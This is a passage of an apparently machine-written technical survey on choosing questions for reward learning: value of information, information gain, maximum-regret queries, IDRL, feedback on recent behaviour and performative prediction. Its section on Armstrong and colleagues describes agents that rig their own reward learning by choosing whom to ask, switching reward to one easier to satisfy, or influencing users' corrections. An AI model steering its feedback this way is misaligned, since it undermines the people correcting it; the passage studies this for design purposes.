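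Choosing one question at a time can go wrong even when a system's beliefs are perfect. For example, a system might choose between a sure payment of 0.6 and a bet that pays 1 if two fair coins match and 0 if they don't. The bet pays 0.5 on average, so the sure payment is better. Looking at only one coin is worth nothing, because the chance of a match is still one half. Looking at both raises the average payment to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, so the two looks together are worth 0.2. A system that calculates the value of one look at a time will never look, even if looking costs almost nothing.

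Preferences can have the same structure. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives an example in which six outcomes form a ring, and the user loves two neighbouring ones (utility above 0.9) and dislikes the other four (below 0.1). All six neighbouring pairs are equally likely to be the loved pair. For each pair, one decision produces either outcome with equal probability, and a seventh decision guarantees a safe outcome worth about 0.75. Without any questions, each of the six gambles averages about 0.35. If the system learns that the user loves a particular outcome, two pairs remain possible and the best gamble averages about 0.725, still below 0.75. No single question changes the decision, so a system using Chajewska and colleagues' method would ask nothing and take the safe outcome. But after learning one loved outcome, the system could identify the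 pair with one more question and get about 0.95.

Boutilier's remedy is to plan the whole interview. The user's utility function is a hidden state that never changes, and at each step the system either asks a question or makes its final decision. If b is the system's current belief and b′ its belief after answer e, the worth of asking q is

Q(b, q) = −cost(q) + γ Σ₍e₎ P(e | b, q) V(b′),

where V(b′) is the worth of the best next step from b′, whether that is a decision or another question. The one-step method in effect allows only decisions there. In the ring example, the two sample interviews that Boutilier shows end after two and three questions. The users were simulated, each question cost 0.02, and answers were wrong 3% of the time.

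Planning ahead takes a lot of computation because there are infinitely many possible beliefs, so Boutilier has to approximate V. The approximation was rough enough that the system sometimes repeated itself, asked nonsensical questions or kept asking after it had enough information to decide. The one-step method misses some useful questions, but it is far easier to compute, and it worked well on average in the prenatal example.

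### The decisions on the list

An answer has value only for the decisions that the calculation includes. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes an assistant booking a flight for its owner, Alice, who says she wants a short flight but usually buys a cheap one. She can take a 9-hour flight for $1, a 5-hour flight for $2, a 2-hour flight for $6 or a 1-hour flight for $9. One candidate reward function subtracts 9 points per hour and 1 per dollar, and the other subtracts 1 per hour and 9 per dollar.

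If the two candidates are equally likely, the best choice without asking is the $2 flight, which averages −35. With Alice's answer the assistant can always get −18, so the answer is worth 17. If the airline adds a one-hour flight for $1, that flight is best under both candidates, so the answer is worth nothing. If the airline then withdraws that flight, the answer is worth 17 again.

A system also asks too little if it considers only how an answer would help with today's decision. If answering is as bad for Alice as losing 20 points, asking is worthwhile for two trips but not for one. The robot's question about the pear was worth nothing while the wall stood. Suppose the robot had given the pear a 90% chance of being worth 4 and a 10% chance of being worth −10. With the wall gone, the pear route would look best, at 5.6, and the answer would be worth 1.1, because the robot would choose the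 cherry instead if it learned the pear was worth −10. If the robot had expected a 10% chance that somebody would remove the wall, it could have valued the answer at 0.11 in advance.

In the original example, the robot's reward model gave the pear a single score of 4, with no measure of uncertainty. A system that treats its estimate of a reward as certain assigns no value to asking about it, even when the estimate is wrong. Calculating the value of information for a learned reward therefore requires a reward model that represents its own uncertainty reasonably well.

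A designer can't simply ask about every future decision in advance. Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that people would be unhappy with a household robot that had to learn how they want their walls painted before it would bake a cake.

### When a system gains by not asking

In the cases so far, an answer reveals a preference that already exists. When a system learns its reward function while acting to maximise it, an answer can instead determine what the system counts as success. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike et al., 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whatever goal the parent names. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. The child will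 ask the mother even if doing so carries a penalty of 1 under both goals, because 10 − 1 is still more than 1.

Armstrong and colleagues define two conditions that rule out this kind of steering. A learning process is *unriggable* if, at every point, the average of the reward functions that the system might end up with is the same whatever it does next. It is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the world, which the system can discover but not choose. Formally, there must be fixed probabilities P(R | μ) of each reward function R in each possible world μ, such that after any history h of actions and observations

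P(R | h) = Σ₍μ₎ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a system plays white or black at chess, and the system is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can switch the reward so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. With or without the switch, the reward is equally likely to be for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is easier than winning, so the system makes the switch.

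The team tested the parent example with a simulated robot on a small grid, with money on one side and a stethoscope on the other. Each move carried a penalty of 0.1. Until the robot asked a parent, it gave each goal a weight of one half. For comparison, a second robot used the goal that the mother *would* name if asked, which the team treated as the correct goal. This counterfactual definition makes the process uninfluenceable, because nothing the robot does can change what she would have said.

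| Parents' answers | Learning process | Return the first robot expects | Its true return | Second robot's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Riggable | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Riggable | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, each equally likely to be either | Unriggable but influenceable | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same, equally likely to be either | Uninfluenceable | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

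When both parents would say "doctor", the first robot knows this and avoids them. If it asked the father, who is nearer, its goal would become the stethoscope and it could expect only 0.7. If it doesn't ask, it keeps half its weight on the money and expects 4.9. This apparent negative value of information is consistent with Good's result, because an ideal reasoner that knew what both parents would say would already have settled on "doctor", while the first robot's weights change only when somebody speaks to it. In the opposite case, where the mother would say "banker", the robot walks over to hear an answer it already knows and loses 0.4 by doing so.

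When the parents' answers are independent, the robot asks the father because he is closer. It ends up with the wrong goal whenever the parents disagree, so its true return is less than half of what it expects.

The counterfactual definition solves these problems on the grid, but someone has to decide beforehand whose answer counts and what "asking" means. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while the system runs will almost certainly be riggable. A designer who wants users to be able to correct the system later must therefore accept some risk that the system will try to influence those corrections.

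## Choosing which questions to ask about a reward

In principle, a system could choose its questions by their value of information, but it would have to work out the best policy after every possible answer to every question. This is quick for a robot with two routes, but not for a system that needs hours of training to find a single policy. Lindner and colleagues tried an older method that works out a new policy for every question it considers, and could run it on small grids but not on simulated swimming and walking robots. Researchers therefore score questions with measures that need less computation. Some of these measures count any information about the reward function, while others count only information that helps the system choose a policy.

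### Learning as much as possible about the reward

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, score questions by *information gain*. They assume that the reward for a behaviour is a weighted sum of known features, such as a robot's speed and its distance from obstacles, so the unknown is the list of weights ω. Each question Q shows a person two behaviours and asks which is better. Its score is

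information gain = H(answer) − average over ω of H(answer | ω),

where H is entropy, which measures in bits how hard something is to predict. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 and a certain outcome 0. The first term is high when the robot can't predict the answer. The second is high when the person would hesitate even though they know their own wishes.

Suppose the robot thinks either answer is equally likely. If the person would choose correctly 95% of the time, the question yields 0.71 bits of information. If the two behaviours are so similar that the person would be right only 55% of the time, it yields 0.007 bits. A robot that considered only its own uncertainty might ask whether to reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. That question splits the range of speeds in half, but nobody could answer it reliably. An earlier method, volume removal, has this fault in an extreme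 form. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing the person two identical behaviours achieves the method's best possible score.

They compared the two methods with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 people on a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method without knowing which was which. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

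Information gain counts every bit about the weights equally, whether or not a decision depends on it. Suppose the food-collecting robot doesn't know whether its user prefers apples or corn, or whether the user likes or dislikes cherries, and all four combinations are equally likely. If the user answers reliably, asking about either preference yields one bit, but only the question about apples and corn helps the robot choose a route.

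Bıyık and colleagues' stopping rule has the same limitation. The robot stops when no question's information gain exceeds the burden of answering it, so someone has to express that burden in bits. A robot that already knows the best route may keep asking about cherries because it is still unsure about them.

### Comparing behaviours that could each be best

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, choose questions by how much a mistake would matter. Take two candidate lists of weights, w and w′, and find the best path under each. Let R(w, w′) be the regret of following w's best path if w′ is true. The system then picks the pair of candidates with the highest

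P(w) P(w′) [R(w, w′) + R(w′, w)],

where the probabilities reflect the answers so far, and asks the person to choose between the two paths.

Suppose one candidate scores the apple at 3 and the corn at 2, and another scores them at 1 and 4. Taking the apple route when the second candidate is true loses 3, and taking the corn route when the first is true loses 1, so the bracket is 4. A third candidate agrees with the first except that it scores the cherry at 50. Those two differ enormously as lists of numbers, but they lead to the same route, so the bracket is 0 and the robot never asks a question to tell them apart. (Wilde and colleagues measure regret as a ratio of costs. The difference used here also works when rewards can be negative.)

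They compared the maximum-regret rule with information gain in three simulated tasks, with ten questions in each run. In a driving task with four features, both rules led to equally good driving, although information gain estimated the weights more accurately. With more features, the maximum-regret rule had almost no error after eight questions in three-quarters of the runs. Information gain made little progress after six questions, and in some runs its path was still 20% worse than the best one. The third task had 19 weights, one for each of 18 areas that a robot could cross and one for time. The maximum-regret rule found the best path in nearly all runs after five questions. Both rules estimated the weights equally badly overall, so the better paths came from learning what mattered about the weights for choosing a path.

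The questions were also easier. In the driving task, simulated users answered correctly 94% of the time, compared with 84% when questions were chosen by information gain. Two paths with a large regret between them are usually easy to tell apart, so the rule tends to produce easy questions even though it isn't designed to.

The rule can only compare complete behaviours, and it needs a solver that can find the best path for any weights. Lindner and colleagues found that it did worse in their tests than Wilde and colleagues had reported, and they couldn't find out why because the original code was not public.

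### Information Directed Reward Learning

Lindner and colleagues' own method, Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL), can use many kinds of question, including ratings of a single situation or a short clip. It starts with a probability distribution over reward functions and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a reward function at random from the distribution and find the best policy for it. Do this several times, to get a small set of plausibly optimal policies.
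2. Find the two policies in the set whose difference in return is most uncertain.
3. Ask the question whose answer is expected to reduce that uncertainty most.
4. Update the distribution with the answer.

When the questions run out, the system follows the best policy for the average reward function.

The calculation is simplest when the beliefs about rewards are Gaussian, meaning that they follow bell curves. The entropy of a Gaussian rises with its variance, so the system can work with variances throughout. If vᵢ is the number of visits that one policy makes to situation i minus the number that the other makes, then

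variance of the difference in return = Σ₍i,j₎ vᵢ vⱼ Cov(rᵢ, rⱼ),

where Cov(rᵢ, rⱼ) is the covariance of the two rewards, which for i = j is simply the variance. The visits are the same ones that appeared in the regret inequality. In this Gaussian model, the variance that remains after a question doesn't depend on the answer, so the system can calculate it before asking.

Suppose the food-collecting robot's beliefs about the four foods are independent, with variances of 9 for the cherry, 16 for the pear, 4 for the apple and 1 for the corn. The user can rate any one food almost exactly. The table shows how uncertain the robot would be after each rating.

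| Food rated | Variance of the cherry-and-apple return | Variance of the cherry-and-corn return | Variance of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 10 | 5 |
| Cherry | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Pear | 13 | 10 | 5 |
| Apple | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Corn | 13 | 9 | 4 |

A robot trying to learn as much as possible about the rewards would ask about the pear, since that is where it is most uncertain. A robot trying to estimate the two returns would ask about the cherry, which would make both estimates much more precise but leave the choice between them just as uncertain. IDRL asks about the apple because it targets the difference between the returns, which determines the choice, rather than each return separately.

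If users who like apples also tend to like corn, the covariance of the two rewards is positive, and their difference is less uncertain than it would be if the rewards were uncorrelated. With a covariance of 1.5, the variance of the difference is 4 + 1 − 2 × 1.5 = 2 instead of 5. A question about a food on neither route can also be useful if that food's reward is correlated with the apple's or the corn's.

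Lindner and colleagues considered asking the question that reveals the most about which policy is best. They rejected this partly because the system would have to keep a probability for every possible policy, and partly because it would use questions to distinguish policies with nearly the same return.

Variance is still only a substitute for the value of information. If the apple route were ahead by 20 on average, with a variance of 5, the difference would be uncertain, but no likely answer would change the choice. IDRL's first step usually avoids such questions. The corn route would almost never be best under a randomly drawn reward function, so it wouldn't be among the policies the robot compares.

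### How many questions the method saves

The clearest results come from two tasks in which a simulated robot has to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. One robot swims and the other walks on four legs. The system could choose 20 short clips of movement for a simulated expert to rate. The reward function had 39 weights, so 20 ratings were too few to learn them all. The table gives the regret of the final policy. IDRL appears four times because the team varied how often the method recomputed its set of plausibly optimal policies.

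| Method | Regret, swimmer | Regret, ant |
|---|---|---|
| Clips chosen at random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Expected improvement (looks for the highest-rated clip) | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| IDRL, 20 updates | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, 4 updates | 2.8 | 5 |
| IDRL, 2 updates | 5.1 | 8 |
| IDRL, 1 update | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing clips by information gain about the whole reward did no better than choosing them at random. Both methods spread their questions along the corridor, including parts that mattered little for improving the policy. IDRL first asked about clips near the start, where its early policies stayed, and then about clips further along as its policies learned to travel further. Its policies were far better than those of the other methods, though its reward function wasn't necessarily more accurate overall.

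The method takes much more computing. With frequent updates it ran for about 40 hours on each task, while the simpler methods took two or three hours. Updating the set only once cut this to about 20 hours for the swimmer and 10 for the ant, and regret was still lower than with any of the other methods. The extra computing is easier to justify if each answer takes an expert an hour than if it takes a passer-by five seconds.

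IDRL's advantage was smaller or less consistent in other tests. In the driving task that Wilde and colleagues used, it was only slightly better than information gain. The team then built a version for neural networks, which treats only the last layer of the reward model as uncertain, and tested it on eight standard movement tasks with 1,400 simulated comparisons in each. On average, this version learned good policies faster than information gain or random choice. It was clearly better at making a one-legged robot hop and about equal at making a two-legged one walk, but it did worse than random choice in a few tasks, including one that involved running. It also took about 80 hours on a graphics processor instead of 20.

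Lindner and colleagues suspect that much of this variation came from which clips were available to ask about. A scoring rule can only choose among the questions it is given. The neural-network version took its clips from the current policy and from other plausibly optimal policies. Adding clips from these other policies usually helped, but not in every task. This was not a problem in the corridor tasks, because a separate exploration policy had already supplied clips from the whole corridor.

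Sometimes a system has to explore before it can find out what a person would do. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) tests a system that does this while concentrating on plausibly optimal policies. In a small world with four paths, the system needed about 10,800 observations to reach a fixed level of regret. Random exploration needed 17,800, and a simpler version that tried to reduce uncertainty about all policies needed 24,200. The full version also predicted how much it would learn from each round of exploration, so its advantage over the simpler version can't all be attributed to its narrower focus. In three other small test worlds, the methods performed about equally well or differed much less.

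### Whether the answers help in other situations

Lindner and colleagues warn that IDRL may not be the best way to learn a reward model that generalises, because they designed it to find a good policy in a single environment. They suggest that a future version could look for rewards that lead to good policies across a range of environments.

Wilde and colleagues' data give some idea of when this matters. They took many imperfect estimates of a simulated driver's wishes and measured how far each estimate's weights were from the true ones and how much worse the driving it produced was in the training scenario. They then moved the other car to five new starting positions. Worse driving in the training scenario had a correlation of 0.92 with worse driving in the new ones, while error in the weights had a correlation of only 0.28. With more features, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27.

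Judging a reward model by its decisions therefore worked better than judging it by its parameters, even in new scenarios. But in the task with 18 areas to cross, neither measure predicted anything. Speed and distance from other cars matter on every stretch of road, so learning about them in one place helps in another. Each of the 18 areas, like the pear behind the wall, had its own weight, and a robot that never needed to cross an area learned little about it.

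### Letting the designer choose what has to be right

Ellis and colleagues' method lets a designer take account of where the reward model will be used, through the chosen measure of agreement between two reward functions, f(w, w′). The system would like to know how well its estimate agrees with the true reward function, but it doesn't know the true one. It therefore draws two candidates from its current beliefs and treats one as if it were the truth. The score of a question Q is the agreement it expects between two such candidates after the answer:

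score(Q) = Σ₍q₎ E[P(q | Q, w) P(q | Q, w′) f(w, w′)] / E[P(q | Q, w)].

The sum is over the possible answers q, and E is the average over candidates drawn from current beliefs. Both probabilities appear in the numerator because the answer reweights both candidates by Bayes' rule. The formula uses only beliefs held before the answer, so the system doesn't have to recompute beliefs for every question it considers. Unlike the maximum-regret rule, the formula also doesn't require finding the best policy for each candidate.

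In the earlier example, the user may prefer apples or corn and may like or dislike cherries. Let f be 0 if two candidates lead to the same route and −1 if they don't. Before any question, two random candidates disagree half the time, so f averages −0.5. Asking about apples and corn raises the average to 0, while asking about cherries leaves it at −0.5, although both answers give one bit of information. If the designer adds a later decision that depends only on cherries, and f becomes −1 times the number of disagreements over both decisions, the average starts at −1. Either question then raises it to −0.5, so the two are equally good.

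Ellis and colleagues tried three versions of f. The first checks whether two reward functions predict the same answers to a set of comparisons. The second is the EPIC distance. The third turns each function's rewards for a set of behaviours into probabilities of choosing each behaviour, and measures how far apart the two functions' probabilities are. They compared these versions with information gain in three experiments, all using simulated answers, about 95% of which were correct.

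The first experiment used artificial data with 15 features. Every feature followed a bell curve in the data the system could ask about, but ten of them were always close to 1 or −1 in the target data. Both versions of f that the team could apply here beat information gain on both measures of agreement, and each did best on the measure it was designed to improve.

In the second, a robot arm had to learn where to hold a spoon when feeding a patient. The system asked about the movements of one model of arm, but the reward function would be used on another. All three versions beat information gain on all three measures, even though only the position of the spoon was unknown.

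The third experiment used comments from two Reddit forums. The system asked about the quality of answers to questions about pets and then had to judge answers about philosophy. Both versions the team tested did better than information gain. The version that aims to predict comparisons also did best on the other version's measure. The team hadn't expected this and thinks it may come from choosing questions one at a time. The "true" judgements of quality came from random weights on features such as readability and sentiment, so this experiment doesn't show that people's views about writing carry over from pets to philosophy.

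The better questions improved agreement between reward functions by as much as 85%. The team didn't train policies on the learned rewards, so we don't know how much those questions would have reduced regret.

### Asking about what people failed to convey

Before a robot asks questions, a person may show it what to do. While concentrating on keeping a cup of coffee level, they may forget to keep it away from someone sitting nearby. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) detect such gaps with an earlier method that sorts features into those the person taught well, those they taught badly and those irrelevant to the task.

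Their system still chooses questions by information gain, but it first changes the beliefs used to calculate that gain. It keeps what the demonstrations showed about the well-taught features. For the badly taught features, it discards the evidence and treats every weight as equally plausible. For irrelevant features, it assumes a weight near zero. Almost all the remaining uncertainty is then about the badly taught features, so questions about them have the highest information gain.

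They tested this with a simulated arm carrying a utensil past a stove or a cup of coffee past a laptop. The score was the true reward of the 20 paths that the learned reward function rated highest, so it measured the quality of choices rather than the accuracy of the weights. The method scored 13.0% higher than standard information gain after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten, averaged over 20 combinations of scene and badly taught features. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions in one of the stove settings.

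The team also tried aiming questions at the badly taught features without changing the beliefs first. This did worse than changing the beliefs, which suggests that choosing better questions isn't enough when a system starts out confident about something false, like the robot that was sure the pear was worth 4. But changing the beliefs can also do harm. If a feature is wrongly classed as badly taught, the system discards good evidence and starts from a worse position.

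Before each set of questions, the system can also show the person which features are uncertain and ask them to concentrate on those. Twelve people tried the method with and without these explanations, and with and without the corrected beliefs. They answered ten questions in each of two coffee-carrying tasks under each condition. Corrected beliefs and explanations each led to better learned rewards, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer. But the study gave the system a correct list of badly taught features, so it didn't test how well those features can be identified, which is the step most likely to go wrong.

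Some participants disliked being told what to look at, and one was unsure how much weight to give the named feature against the others. That weighting matters because somebody who looks only at the distance between the cup and the person can't show how much spilled coffee they would accept to increase that distance. In simulations where the person had taught only one feature badly, explanations helped for the first few questions, but the results then got worse. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instructions as the system learns, but they haven't tested this.

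Their method targets gaps in teaching, which may not affect a decision. If a person taught a relevant feature badly but every good path had the same amount of it, the belief correction would still mark the feature as something to learn.

### Comparisons for language models

For a language model, choosing a question means choosing a prompt and two responses for someone to compare. In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) note that most practical systems pick prompts at random, and they prove that this can leave a large error.

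Their example has N prompts and two features that make a response good, which we can call clarity and accuracy. On all prompts but one, the better response is clearer and the two responses are equally accurate. On the remaining prompt, the better response is less clear but more accurate. A random sample will probably miss that prompt, and the reward model will then learn to reward clarity alone and score the worse response to that prompt higher. With 1,000 prompts and 50 comparisons, the chance of this is at least 90%, and the loss on the missed prompt is 6.9.

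Das and colleagues judge a policy by its worst prompt. If all 1,000 prompts were equally common, random sampling would have an average loss of only about 0.007 and would look almost perfect. The average is a good enough measure if the rare prompt asks for a joke, but not if it asks about a drug overdose.

Their algorithm chooses the prompt and the pair of responses whose difference in score is most uncertain. If z is the difference between the responses' features, the uncertainty is √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H is a matrix that grows with each comparison in the directions tested. If the reward is linear in known features and their other assumptions hold, the loss on the worst prompt shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T comparisons. The expression is closely related to IDRL's variance, but IDRL compares two policies that might be best, while this algorithm compares any two responses and so also uses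 comparisons to tell bad responses from worse ones. In tests with two small language models, one writing film reviews and the other answering as an assistant, the algorithm did better than random sampling. Asghari and colleagues' more recent algorithm also relies on the reward model's uncertainty.

All these methods interpret answers through a model of how people choose, usually the Bradley–Terry formula or something close to it. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, examines what happens if people don't notice everything that matters. In Xing's model, the true difference in reward Δ affects the choice only after multiplication by an attention factor β:

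P(A over B) = σ(η + βΔ),

where η is a tendency to pick A for other reasons, such as its length or its position on the screen. Suppose A is better by 3 because B contains a subtle error, and η is zero. With full attention (β = 1), people would choose A 95% of the time. If β is 0.1 because few people check, they choose it 57% of the time, and a standard reward model concludes that A is better by only 0.3.

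This error affects the choice of later questions. A method that selects for large differences in return would estimate a near tie here and move on to a different question. Repeating the question would eventually show that A is better, but not by how much, because the answers depend only on the product of β and Δ. With β at 0.1, this would take about 100 times as many answers as with full attention. Xing concludes that choosing questions well can't make up for people's lack of attention. Telling people what to look for, as Merker and colleagues did, might raise β, but only if somebody already suspects where the hidden difference is.

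## Collecting feedback on what the policy is doing now

A simpler way to target feedback is to ask only about the system's recent behaviour. This behaviour comes from the policy that the feedback has to improve, so the method doesn't require calculating information gain or searching for plausibly optimal policies.

### Labelling recent behaviour

*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) starts from the puzzling finding that elaborate methods for choosing informative comparisons often did little better than choosing at random. *LEMUR* (2026) reports an example in which choosing the most uncertain pairs of clips was only modestly better than random choice, and the amount of behaviour each question covered mattered more.

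Hu and colleagues looked at where the clips that people are asked to compare come from. Many systems store all their past experience and learn from it repeatedly, so they need to gather less. They also draw the clips from this store, much of which dates from policies the system has since abandoned. A clip can be informative about the reward function as a whole but show behaviour that the current policy would hardly ever produce. Hu and colleagues call this *query-policy misalignment*. Systems that learn only from their latest experience avoid the problem but need far more experience.

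Their remedy makes three changes to an earlier method called PEBBLE:

- The system picks clips at random from its latest 10 attempts at the task (30 or 60 in the robot-arm tasks).
- Half of the experience used to train the policy also comes from these attempts, where the reward model should be most accurate.
- Each answer is reused for 20 pairs of shorter clips cut from the original pair.

Answers from earlier rounds stay in the training data.

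They tested the method on six movement tasks and three robot-arm tasks. A simulated person always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Two earlier methods, PEBBLE and SURF, chose the clips on which several reward models disagreed most. The table gives means and standard deviations over five runs. The last column shows the results of training directly on the true reward.

| Task and number of comparisons | PEBBLE | SURF | Recent behaviour | True reward |
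|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking, 60 | 205 ± 103 | 544 ± 105 | 672 ± 129 | 949 ± 22 |
| Two-legged walking, 100 | 389 ± 163 | 611 ± 171 | 803 ± 133 | 949 ± 22 |
| Two-legged walking, 150 | 571 ± 168 | 830 ± 38 | 862 ± 128 | 949 ± 22 |
| Four-legged walking, 1,000 | 491 ± 301 | 458 ± 169 | 670 ± 302 | 925 ± 20 |
| Humanoid standing, 10,000 | 385 ± 124 | 333 ± 166 | 467 ± 32 | 503 ± 86 |
| Opening a drawer, 3,000 (% success) | 58 ± 41 | 47 ± 43 | 65 ± 43 | 92 ± 17 |

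The results vary widely, by more than 40 percentage points in the drawer task, so the new method's 7-point advantage over PEBBLE there means little. Its consistency is more convincing, because it had the highest mean of the three methods in all 15 reported combinations of task and budget. In three tasks, adding only the first change to PEBBLE improved the results considerably. The new method also did better than PEBBLE in a small test with 100 answers from real people, on a task where a simulated animal had to run.

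Performance fell when the system drew 20% or 50% of its questions from the whole store, a change meant to find high-reward behaviour. In a four-legged running task, drawing on the latest 50 attempts instead of the latest 10 removed the benefit. Drawing on very few attempts also has a drawback, since the clips may be too similar to teach the reward model much.

Lindner and colleagues found that clips from other plausibly optimal policies usually helped. This seems to conflict with Hu and colleagues' result, but Hu and colleagues added behaviour the system used to show rather than behaviour that might turn out to be best.

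The benefit also depended on continuing to collect answers. In the four-legged tasks, the policy at first learned faster than one trained on the true reward, but it stopped improving after the comparisons ended. When the team supplied comparisons throughout training, the policy often kept learning faster, and in four-legged running it finished with a higher score. Hu and colleagues suggest that the learned reward may include information about later consequences, which would make it easier to learn from than the true reward at each step. The stagnation is less surprising, because a reward model fitted to the policy's earlier behaviour may not judge its later behaviour accurately.

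### What accuracy on the policy's own visits guarantees

Let d(s, a) be the current policy's discounted visits, which add up to 1/(1 − γ). Then

|true return − predicted return| = |Σ₍s,a₎ d (r − r̂)| ≤ Σ₍s,a₎ d |r − r̂| = ε/(1 − γ),

where ε is the average size of the error under the policy's visit distribution. If γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.005, the prediction is off by at most 0.5, however wrong the model is elsewhere.

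Hu and colleagues bound the average error in the action value Q(s, a), the return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Over the policy's visits, their bound is ε/(1 − γ) plus any error the system makes when it estimates Q from the learned rewards. In the proof, they note that the error in Q at one step is at most the reward error there plus γ times the error in Q at the next step. They then treat the average error in Q as the same at both steps. This is valid only if one more step leaves the visit distribution unchanged, which is usually false for discounted visits.

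Suppose a policy passes through a line of situations without ever returning to one, γ is 0.9, and only the twentieth reward is wrong. That error affects Q in all of the first twenty situations. Earlier situations have more weight in the visit distribution, but discounting shrinks the error there by the same factor, so each of the twenty adds ε to the average error in Q. That makes 20ε, twice the 10ε that the bound allows. A robot that has settled into a steady walk comes close to meeting the condition, but a task with a beginning and an end may not. The bound on the return holds in both cases.

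Neither bound says whether another policy would be better. To see what is missing, write J for a policy's true return, Ĵ for its return according to the model, π for the current policy and π* for the best one. Then

regret = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π)] + [Ĵ(π) − J(π)].

The middle bracket is at most zero if the system follows the policy that the model ranks highest. Feedback on current behaviour shrinks the last bracket, which is how much the model overrates the current policy. It may not shrink the first, which is how much the model underrates the best policy. For the food-collecting robot that scored the apple at 1.5 and kept choosing the corn, the brackets are 1.5, −0.5 and 0, which add up to its regret of 1.

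A robot learning to walk has an easier task, because it can improve through many small adjustments. Hu and colleagues' learning algorithm also rewards the policy for acting somewhat at random, so the recent clips include slightly better and slightly worse variations. Performance suffered when the team removed this reward. *SENIOR* (2025) builds on their method by rewarding the system for reaching situations it has seldom visited and people seem to prefer, so later questions can draw on better clips. The food-collecting robot has to try the other route, because no small adjustment leads from the corn to the apple.

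### The model helps to choose its own test

The system's policy depends on its reward model and also determines where that model has to be accurate. Feedback collected there changes the model and may change the policy again, so a designer can't specify in advance where accuracy will matter.

For language models, a formula describes this dependence. Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, whose probability for an answer y is π₀(y). The policy that does best under the reward model and the penalty together gives each answer a probability proportional to

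π₀(y) × exp(r̂(y)/λ),

where λ is the strength of the penalty. As *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* points out, judging the reward model by its effect on the policy therefore means weighting its errors exponentially. With λ at 0.5, overrating an answer by 2 multiplies that answer's weight by e⁴, or about 55. Underrating it by 2 divides the weight by 55, so people will seldom see it.

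*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that when people give feedback on the current policy's outputs, features that the reward model overrates become more common in the data and features it underrates disappear. These errors become hard to correct once the policy stops producing varied alternatives. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) instead set the goal of a reward model that is accurate even in situations the system has never visited. Such a model would avoid this problem, but it would have to be accurate in far more situations than people can give feedback on.

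Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied this kind of circle in general. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using the model. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of solution:

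- A model θ is *performatively stable* if no other model would fit D(θ) better. Retraining on the data that the model generates returns the same model.
- A model θ is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower loss when each is judged on the data that it would itself generate.

In a simplified version of the example, a model predicts that an event has probability 0.5 + θ, which makes the true probability 0.7 + 0.2θ. The stable solution is θ = 0.25, where the model predicts 75% and the event happens 75% of the time. But the average squared error is lowest at θ = 0.33, where the model predicts 83% and the event happens 77% of the time. That prediction is less accurate as a probability, but it makes the event more certain and therefore easier to predict.

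Neither property guarantees that people get what they want. Suppose the food-collecting robot repeatedly chooses between the apple and the corn, its user rates what it brings back, and the robot updates its model. The true rewards are still 3 for the apple and 2 for the corn.

| Starting scores (apple, corn) | What happens | Final regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 2 | It takes the corn, learns that it is worth 2, and keeps taking it | 1 |
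| 2.5 and 2 | It takes the apple, learns that it is worth 3, and keeps taking it | 0 |
| 5 and 6 | It takes the corn, learns that it is worth 2, switches to the apple, learns that it is worth 3, and keeps taking it | 0 |

All three end points are stable, and at each one the model predicts every new rating perfectly. They are also performatively optimal, because prediction error cannot be lower than zero. Only the true return distinguishes the first from the other two.

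The robot in the last row does well because its optimism makes it try both foods, but trying things can do harm. If the wall were removed, one trip would correct the robot's guess about the pear, but the return would be −7. A bad draft that only a paid rater reads does much less harm than a bad action in the world.

Retraining may also never settle. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½ and 1 otherwise, so a model retrained on the latest outcome alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The robot would behave similarly if it forgot old ratings and returned to its guess of 4 each time it avoided the pear.

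Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles if changes in the model shift the data weakly enough. Let s measure how far the data distribution moves when the parameters change, b how quickly the gradient of the loss can change, and c the minimum curvature of the loss. Retraining converges to a single stable point if s < c/b. If the loss changes at a rate of at most L as the data change, every stable point is also within 2Ls/c of every optimal point. The result doesn't cover the robot's choice between two routes. An arbitrarily small change in a score can switch the route, so no finite s is large enough.

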